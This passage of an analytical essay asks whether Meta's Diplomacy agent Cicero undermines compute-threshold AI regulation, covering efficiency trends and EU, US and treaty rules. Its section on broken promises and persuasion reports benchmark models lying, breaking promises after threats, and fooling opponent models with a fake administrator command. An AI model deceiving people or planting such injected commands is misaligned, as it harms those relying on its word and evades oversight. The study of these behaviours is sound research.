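| Activity | Simulator | Score | Human records | Language for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other board games with talk | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Haggling on an online marketplace | Partly | Yes | Many, held by the company | Yes |
| Trading on a stock exchange | Partly | Yes | Many, but without talk | Yes |
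| Salary negotiation | No | Partly | Few | Partly |
| Fraud by message | No | Yes | Scattered | No |
| Election campaigning | No | Rarely | Many, but hard to compare | No |
| Negotiation between states | No | No | Few | No |

Online haggling is the closest match to a game like Diplomacy. The moves are offers, acceptances and refusals, the score is the price, and a large marketplace may hold records of millions of conversations and their outcomes. There is no simulator of how people respond to offers, but a model trained on these records could stand in for one. A system like Cicero built for haggling might cost its customers money, but it is hard to see how it could do more serious harm.

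Fraud has a clear score, the money taken, but little else that Cicero's method needs. A fraudster can say almost anything and try almost any approach, so nobody can list the possible moves as they can the orders in Diplomacy. Cicero's method is therefore least suited to the most alarming uses of strategic conversation. Someone building an automated swindler in 2026 would start from a general language model, which can already write about bank accounts and family emergencies.

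Applying the recipe to a new domain also takes insight into that domain. In one example from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, only two of Austria's possible actions break up a strong French position, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA found such moves because its makers had it generate new actions by starting with a good set of orders and changing those of neighbouring units, on the theory that nearby units usually need to act together. Choosing new actions at random worked much less well. A team that applied the recipe to price negotiations would have to find another way to identify which choices need to be made together.

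AI may soon do more of this engineering. A language model wrote the rules and much of the code for Li and colleagues' new games, and another checked the code by writing its own version from the same description. But working games are still hard to generate. For GG-Bench, an earlier project that they describe, a language model wrote 1,000 two-player games, and only 126 passed the checks. The rules a programmer writes also fully specify what happens next in a game, but no amount of programming can do this for a salary negotiation.

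### Many narrow systems joined together

Suppose developers built a hundred of these systems anyway, for haggling, trading, scheduling and so on, and connected them. Each could stay far below any compute threshold while the combined system covered a good part of economic life.

Such a collection would do impressive, competent work in a hundred domains, but it would not meet the first of the five marks, because somebody would have had to train a system for each domain. It would also fail outright at coping with the unfamiliar. If a supplier went bankrupt and no system in the collection dealt with bankruptcy, the task would go to the wrong system or to none.

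Long plans are harder still, because they cross domains. A plan to open a shop involves a lease, a loan, staff and stock, and a delay in one affects the others. The haggling system can get a good price for the lease but can't detect that the loan has fallen through and the lease is no longer needed. None of the parts represents its own situation, such as who runs it and who could switch it off. The trading system could make money, which is part of gaining resources, but it couldn't spend the money on anything except more trades.

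Liu and colleagues combined domains differently, by training a single general model on all three games. Against Gemini, it averaged 59.5% over six games, three of which it had not trained on, while the best single-game specialist averaged 52.9%. The general model was somewhat worse at trading than the trading specialist. Because one model did all of the learning, some of what it learned was useful in more than one game, which doesn't happen when each task is passed to a separate specialist.

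The collection could do much better with a coordinator that broke goals into tasks, gave each one to the right system, noticed failures and changed the plan. People can fill that role, using the narrow systems as tools, but then the general agency is theirs. That may still be dangerous, but it is a case for version 3a.

A machine coordinator would have to understand leases, loans and bankruptcies well enough to see how they affect each other, and handle whatever no specialist covers. It would then have most of the five marks itself. The specialists would make it more effective, and because it wouldn't have to learn their specialties, it might need less training compute than a general model that did everything itself.

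Regulators would also have to decide how to count training compute across a collection of systems. A hundred systems with Cicero's training compute would total about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8 × 10^23 if they all shared one copy of R2C2, so the collection could fall on either side of a 10^24 cap. Each system counted separately would be far below it. The coordinator is the better target, but a compute limit would cover it only if training a model general enough to coordinate the systems still takes a lot of compute.

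## Whether general models will soon be as cheap

A compute limit would cover that coordinator only as long as general models take a lot of compute to train. According to version 3c of the argument, this will soon change, and Cicero is an early sign of it. Taken literally, that means a general model will soon need no more than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as Cicero did. Critics of compute limits need only the weaker claim that general models will take less compute than the limit in force, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP is 5,000 times Cicero's total.

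### Ordinary language models at the Diplomacy board

Cicero needed special training for nearly everything it did. By 2025, general language models could play Diplomacy, including the negotiation, without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness, which is software that describes the game to a language model in text and turns its replies into messages and orders. For each unit, the text lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres to capture and the legal moves. The model also gets its goals, a private diary and a label for its relationship with each other player, from enemy to ally. After negotiating, it writes itself a summary, because it won't have the full conversation when it chooses its orders. If it replies too late or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that also fails,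 the unit stays where it is.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected play. Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, at first ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Blunt instructions to attack reduced this to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, another model of the same size, won three of ten games as France with the basic instructions and nine of ten with the aggressive ones. This improvement took no training compute, so a limit on training compute would not cover it.

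Models with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish whole games for about a dollar a game. To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small. The games ran up to the game-year 1925, with three rounds of negotiation a turn. A model's score is the number of years it survived plus the supply centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. If the years count from 1900, a France that survives to the end with five centres scores 30.

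The table lists some of these scores with rough estimates of training compute. The Llama figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the Llama 3 model of the same size. The others use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The calculations for the two Qwen3 models use 36 trillion tokens and count only the parameters active for a given token. Those for Mistral-Small and Gemma assume ten trillion tokens.

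| Model | Diplomacy score | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Cicero's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | probably above 10^25 | over 500 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 300 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 240 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6 × 10^23 | 30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 7 × 10^23 | 35 |

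In 2025, playing Diplomacy with a general model took at least 30 times Cicero's training compute, and the models trained with the least compute played badly. Gemma's score is about what France, which starts with three centres, would get by surviving with four or five. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14% of the models' orders. None of the models played against people or Cicero, so there is no reason to think that even o3 played at Cicero's level. These results are evidence against 3c if it is read literally.

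The looser reading has more support. Llama-3.3-70B, which is probably below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, came within the margin of error of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. That result may overstate Llama's ability, since opponents as weak as Devstral-Small don't separate good players from very good ones. Duffy and colleagues suggest that strategic reasoning may level off at a fairly small scale, but it's hard to tell with these opponents. Llama's training compute is also well above the 10^24 FLOP caps in both draft treaties.

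Other projects have combined general language models with some training on the game. Duffy and colleagues mention Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which relies on a small amount of fine-tuning. The compute for such systems includes the training of the base model as well as any fine-tuning, just as Cicero's total includes R2C2. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the smallest Llama 3 model at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A Diplomacy player built on that model would therefore start at about 36 times Cicero's total, before any training on the game.

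### Broken promises and persuasion

Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises, in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke 51.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.76% measured for Cicero's messages to people, because that figure was a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing.

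Much of this "betrayal" may be incompetence. The models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to support another unit or join an attack, but only 10 to 49% of their promises to stay out of a fight or leave a neighbour alone. Duffy and colleagues read this as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit their options. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a support order has to name the right units and regions. The models often got support orders wrong, and the harness didn't list the possible supports for other players' units. The judging was also rough, with repeated judgements agreeing 84% of the time in a check of 50 messages.

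Individual games are more informative. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy with war unless it pulled two armies back. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway a year and a half later. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey, and o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself, and Russia took Constantinople and moved on Ankara the next turn.

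The harness also prompts each model to record whether it intends to keep its agreements. Researchers could use these notes to separate planned lies from changes of mind, which is hard to do from Cicero's transcripts. The judges in this study saw only messages and orders.

To test persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing using a prescribed approach, and Mistral-Small played everyone else. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. The biggest shifts came from including a fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey. Duffy and colleagues report success rates of 31% for this trick and 11% for lies. People are unlikely to fall for a fake command,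 so these numbers mostly measure how easily Mistral-Small is fooled.

General models keep track of who likes them and can reason about it in words, whereas Cicero's planner had no representation of trust. For example, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew. This may have held it back, since it led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could talk and by only 0.65 when they could. The difference could be chance, but Cicero's planner was never constrained by reluctance to attack an ally. A general model seems a more likely starting point for a skilled manipulator than another Cicero, so it matters how quickly general models are getting cheaper to train.

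### How efficiency gains add up

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find a better network design, cleaner data or a better training method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this kind of progress by the compute it saves. If a model needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain level and a new method gets it there with 2 × 10^24, the gain is fourfold. A developer can use less compute to reach the same level or spend the full 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a better model, so the same discovery improves the most capable models and brings existing abilities within reach of smaller developers.

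Measuring the gain requires a common scale, because models from different years rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one line, even models that have no test in common.

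On this scale GPT-4 gets 1.60, and o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released a year and a half later, gets 2.16. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and thinks o1-mini probably took less than 10^25. So the newer model was clearly better and probably took less than half the training compute, although it also uses more compute on each answer.

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate,

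compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6^t.

If the compute needed for an ability falls sixfold each year, one that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^24 in a year, 2.8 × 10^23 in two and 4.6 × 10^22 in three. The requirement would fall 500-fold, to Cicero's 2 × 10^22, in ln 500 / ln 6, or about three and a half years, which would be the middle of 2030.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed: a little under threefold (a halving every eight months), about threefold, and fourfold, which is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

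| Gain per year | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^25 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Fourfold | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the training compute needed for an ability that now requires the European threshold would fall to the treaties' caps in about two years. The differences between the estimates hardly matter given how long it takes to negotiate a treaty.

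### Whether small models gain as much

A method often saves a different share of compute in a small run than in a large one, but all of the above assumes that the share is the same. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique is only 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25.

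An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

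They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes a larger run. They estimate that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale), and that both improve efficiency more in large runs. Their figures for large runs are extrapolations, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Cicero's main language model.

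*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At this rate, the compute needed would take almost ten years to fall from 10^25 FLOP to Cicero's total, instead of three and a half.

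These results are evidence against the literal reading of 3c. Efficiency gains measured on large models probably overstate how far the required compute will fall, and the final reductions to 10^22 are likely to be the slowest. The results are weaker evidence that a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 would hold, because developers can stay under such a limit while still training large models.

Both studies also leave out reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has produced much of the recent progress. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later tuning. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss but scores only 137. A forecast from pretraining alone would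 have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

*GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling the economics of automation, raises the different possibility that progress cuts the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it advances the frontier. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. This gives critics of thresholds a strong argument, because a regulated company can train the large model and somebody else can copy much of its ability with far less compute. Distillation would weaken a worldwide cap less, because the cap would stop anyone from training a larger teacher model, though small models could still learn from the large ones that already exist.

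### Whether the trend covers agency

Most benchmarks are exams, and a model can pass exams without being a good agent. Ho and colleagues partly address this by comparing their capability scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Scores on their scale explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula gives a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5.

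So the trend probably covers at least one of the five marks of general agency, holding to a long plan. But the tasks behind these time horizons have clear goals and don't depend on judging a rival's mood. The fit is also worse on some individual tests. Predictions of time horizons based on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of practical programming, were less accurate than predictions made without it. The scale does not measure whether a model can gain influence or cope with a hostile opponent, so a sixfold yearly gain on it might overstate or understate growth in the behaviour that worries people about Cicero.

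Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between a model's score in their Diplomacy benchmark and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is weak evidence, but general ability and strategic play seem to rise together, so strategic play will probably require less compute as general ability does.

### Whether a cap would slow the trend

Supporters of caps can argue that banning big training runs would slow the forecast efficiency gains, if the big gains need such runs. Work by Gundlach and colleagues supports this. They point out that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and that this growth, more than new inventions, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. A cap would stop that growth and therefore part of the progress.

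But a cap would also change what researchers work on. A company that wants a better model can now often just buy more chips, whereas under a cap it could stay ahead only by using compute more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large scales, but adds that a lasting constraint on compute might lead to algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic labs try to do today.

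A cap on single runs also leaves most of the resources for this research in place. A data centre that could do one run of 10^27 FLOP could instead do a thousand runs of 10^24, all legal under a 10^24 cap and each testing a different idea. The evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but a cap on its own would probably slow the trend without stopping it. That is presumably why Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research too. A threshold that only adds duties would not slow the trend, and if the duties are burdensome, it gives developers another reason to train efficiently.

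### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

General models are already being trained with less compute than the highest thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). He said that many had used considerably less and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

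California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 to identify frontier models, as 机器之心 points out. Such laws can therefore fail to cover a model that is among the best in the world. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even without slowing its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data consume so much of it.

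In March 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who had just published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick's note, quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI later estimated that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labelled the estimate speculative. If outsiders can't tell whether a well-known model is above 10^26 FLOP, a regulator will need the developer's own records.

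*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because if inspectors watch only the largest clusters, a smaller unmonitored one may soon be enough to train something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and that methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10^26. In his view, what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that may still be a lot.

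Nesov's point is a good argument against reading 3c literally. Even a Claude model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have used 500 times as much compute as Cicero. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, and as much for small runs as for large ones, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP models would take almost five years to fall to Cicero's level. But the point does little to support a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, because some leading models were already trained with less.

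### What Cicero has to do with it

Cicero adds very little to the pressure that Kaplan's figures put on the American thresholds. Its training compute was low because of the game Meta chose, Diplomacy, and the work people put in by hand. The compute needed for general models is falling because of better network designs, better data and more effective reinforcement learning.

Cicero needed less training compute because it was narrow. The models that Duffy and colleagues tested took far more, but they could play Diplomacy without having been built for it. If Cicero is any guide, broad knowledge takes far more compute to acquire than strategy does. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks largely measure broad knowledge, so the savings they found differ from the saving Cicero made by being narrow.

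Version 3c is therefore right about fixed thresholds but wrong to rely on Cicero. Its argument would be much stronger if it cited Kaplan instead. That argument supports lowering limits as efficiency improves, or measuring something besides compute, and a supporter of compute limits can accept it without giving up the idea of a limit.

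## What compute limits are meant to catch, and where Cicero falls

According to premise 4, compute limits miss what their supporters want them to stop. Whether that is true depends on what each limit is for, and the laws and draft treaties are fairly clear about this. Almost all of them target general models, and some exempt narrow systems even when their training compute is well above the limit.

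### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026, mostly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). They did not change the compute threshold, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists as 10^25 FLOP.

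According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and compute is "one of the relevant approximations" for these capabilities. Thresholds should also be "strong predictors of generality". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a narrow system can't pose one, however much harm it does. The threshold is therefore meant to catch the most capable general-purpose models, though a critic may find that definition convenient.

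Crossing the line only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. The developer can contest this, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as its autonomy, number of users and access to tools.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties. According to the European Commission, they must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act gives no compute figure for this tier, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models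 use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". It chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters.

These conditions are only indicative. A model above the compute threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it can do a wide range. The Commission's examples of models that are out of scope include a speech-transcription model and a chess or video-game model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that can't do a wide range of tasks. Cicero, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is close to a combination of the game-playing model and the narrow language model.

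The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the line at 10^22 FLOP, so Cicero falls between the draft line and the final one. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23, which came from academic groups and non-profits, were unrepresentative. The lower line would have made little difference to Cicero, because the Act itself covers only models with "significant generality". R2C2, the chatbot model inside Cicero, would have been harder to classify. It could talk about any subject, and its training took roughly 10^22 FLOP, but it made so many factual errors that it may not have done a wide range of tasks "competently". The Act also exempts models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market.

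Cicero shows how much a compute total can depend on what is counted. The European thresholds apply to models, but Cicero is a system of more than twenty networks, and only its main language model reaches 10^22 FLOP on its own. The Commission wants developers to include the compute used to train any pretrained weights they start from, so R2C2's training would count towards the main language model's total. For the 10^25 threshold, developers may leave out auxiliary models such as value functions, but they must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which would seem to cover self-play games. Their estimates must also be within 30% of the true total. Outsiders can only estimate Cicero's compute to within a ninefold range, but Meta has the records to be much more precise.

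### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one that has broad training data and general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and amendments have brought its duties close to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also includes Illinois, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Cicero was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and even a larger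 version would not be general enough to meet California's definition of a foundation model.

The rescinded US executive order of 2023 set a lower compute threshold for one kind of specialised model. The general threshold was 10^26, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23. The drafters evidently thought that a narrow model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. They wrote a separate threshold for that domain and did not lower the general one.

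Three bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

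The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, described requirements that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A test based on developer size would treat Cicero differently from one based on training compute. Meta is one of the largest AI developers, so it would have been covered in 2022 regardless of how much compute it used to train Cicero, while a small company with an identical program would not. But the bills are about advanced models, and Cicero would hardly have qualified as one, so the requirements would probably have applied to Meta's other work.

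The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so the office could in effect set a compute cap and revise it without a new law. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

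### Two draft treaties

The treaties set lower limits and make fewer exceptions for narrow systems. Miotti would ban building, possessing or using a system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so his ban would also cover models already in use. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. This tier has no exemption for narrow systems, and Cicero's training compute is about twenty times its lower limit. The draft also lets countries add rules based on a system's domain or dangerous capabilities, so a signatory could regulate a program for swindling people however little compute it took.

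Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like Aguirre, they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with current algorithms, with some margin for better algorithms. For training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing.

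Whether Cicero would need their approval depends on what counts as one training run. The draft's definition covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, and explicitly includes self-play. If all of Cicero's training counts together, the total is about twice the threshold. If each network counts separately, only R2C2 reaches the threshold, and only just. Inspectors would also have to confirm that a run uses only techniques on an approved list. Cicero's way of combining self-play with a model of human habits was new when Meta developed it, so they might have stopped Cicero for that reason rather than for its size.

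The draft also requires countries to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, or 15,840 trillion operations a second, in a monitored facility. The 128 V100s on which Meta trained R2C2 could do 16,000 trillion, 1% over the limit. Somebody with a slightly smaller cluster could break the rules and train another Cicero unobserved in about six weeks. Reaching 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would take five to seven years at the speed Meta got from its V100s. The limit on clusters therefore protects the cap well but does little to enforce the lower tier.

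Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency than about the steady trend, since a jump might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Most of the work on Cicero would probably have been allowed, since a better Diplomacy planner doesn't improve a general model, but a general method for connecting language models to planners might have been restricted.

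| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Main duty | Narrow systems | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | Notify, test, report incidents | Outside the definition | Out |
| Commission guidelines | 10^23, plus language, image or video generation | Document the model and its data | Out, even above the line | Out |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | California covers only general models | Out |
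| Miotti, lower tier | 10^21 | Show safeguards | No exemption | In |
| Scher and colleagues, lower tier | 10^22 | Get approval, accept inspectors | Exemptions at the authority's discretion | Probably in |
| Both treaties, cap | 10^24 | Do not train | None in Miotti; possible in Scher and colleagues | Below the cap |

### The case for a first filter, and Hooker's case against

Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds as a first filter, add that a high threshold mostly spares small developers, because compute is expensive. Other measures also come too late for an early check. Benchmark scores, for example, are available only after training, and user numbers later still. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI also argue for thresholds as an initial filter. Defenders of this view want other rules for risky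 models trained with little compute, usually citing specialised biology models.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, disputes the link between compute and risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones, and argues that the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to last. Better data, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools also improve performance a lot, and a count of training compute largely leaves them out. If governments use thresholds at all, she wants them to adjust the numbers as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

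Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. In the examples that the European Commission used to set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text. Comparing models by parameter count can therefore exaggerate how often a model trained with little compute beats one trained with a lot.

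Hooker is right to criticize fixed thresholds, though. The European system already follows part of her advice, since the Commission must update its threshold when necessary and can designate models on other grounds. A fixed threshold of 10^26 has neither safeguard.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and inference

Developers can also get around a threshold without better algorithms, for example by fine-tuning (further training) somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but neither company has exceeded the limit that applies to it. The Commission could still step in, because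 its underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

Cicero's language model was made in much this way, except that Meta both built the base model, R2C2, and trained it further on Diplomacy. The further training probably used less than a third of the compute used to train R2C2. So if another company had built R2C2, Meta probably wouldn't have had a developer's duties under the one-third rule, even if the resulting model had been general-purpose.

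California's count includes any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. Scher and colleagues go further, setting a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on any additional training of models that exist when their proposed agreement takes effect. They estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are free to download, so inspectors could no longer prevent people from using them but could try to prevent large changes to them.

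Distillation leaves a bigger gap, because the Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. A parent that took 10^26 FLOP to train might use 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens with it would take 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on that text would take 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's official total would be 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-seventeenth of the upper European threshold, even though it would inherit some of the abilities of a parent trained with ten times the threshold. If the developer made the text public, the 4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate it would no longer count either.

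New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. But at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, compute for the student model in this example would cost about $400,000, so that version would still not have covered it.

The third gap is inference, the compute that a model uses when it runs, as Cicero does when it searches one turn ahead. It doesn't count toward any of these thresholds unless the developer uses the results for further training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models which improve by thinking longer could weaken their agreement. Their limit on clusters helps, because running a system at scale also takes chips. The 56 V100s that ran Cicero in its league have less than half the computing power of the smallest cluster the agreement would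 monitor. But a version holding a hundred thousand conversations at once, replying in each every ten minutes, would exceed that limit about two hundredfold.

All three gaps matter more for general models than for Cicero. A distilled chatbot with tools that uses a lot of compute at inference could have several of the marks of general agency and still have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether Cicero is a counterexample

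The European threshold is meant to identify the most capable general-purpose models. Cicero isn't one, so leaving it out is not a failure of the threshold. The leading Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however, are counterexamples to the American thresholds, because they are the kind of model those laws are meant to cover.

Critics of compute limits have their strongest case in California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does what would be theft if a person did it, including theft by deception. A single incident must cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the model must have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a narrow program below that threshold swindled people out of more than $1 billion, it would do a kind of harm the legislature had in mind, but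 the law would not apply. This gap is real, but Cicero does not show that anyone can build such a program with little compute, because it is less persuasive than an ordinary Diplomacy player and its method does not suit fraud.

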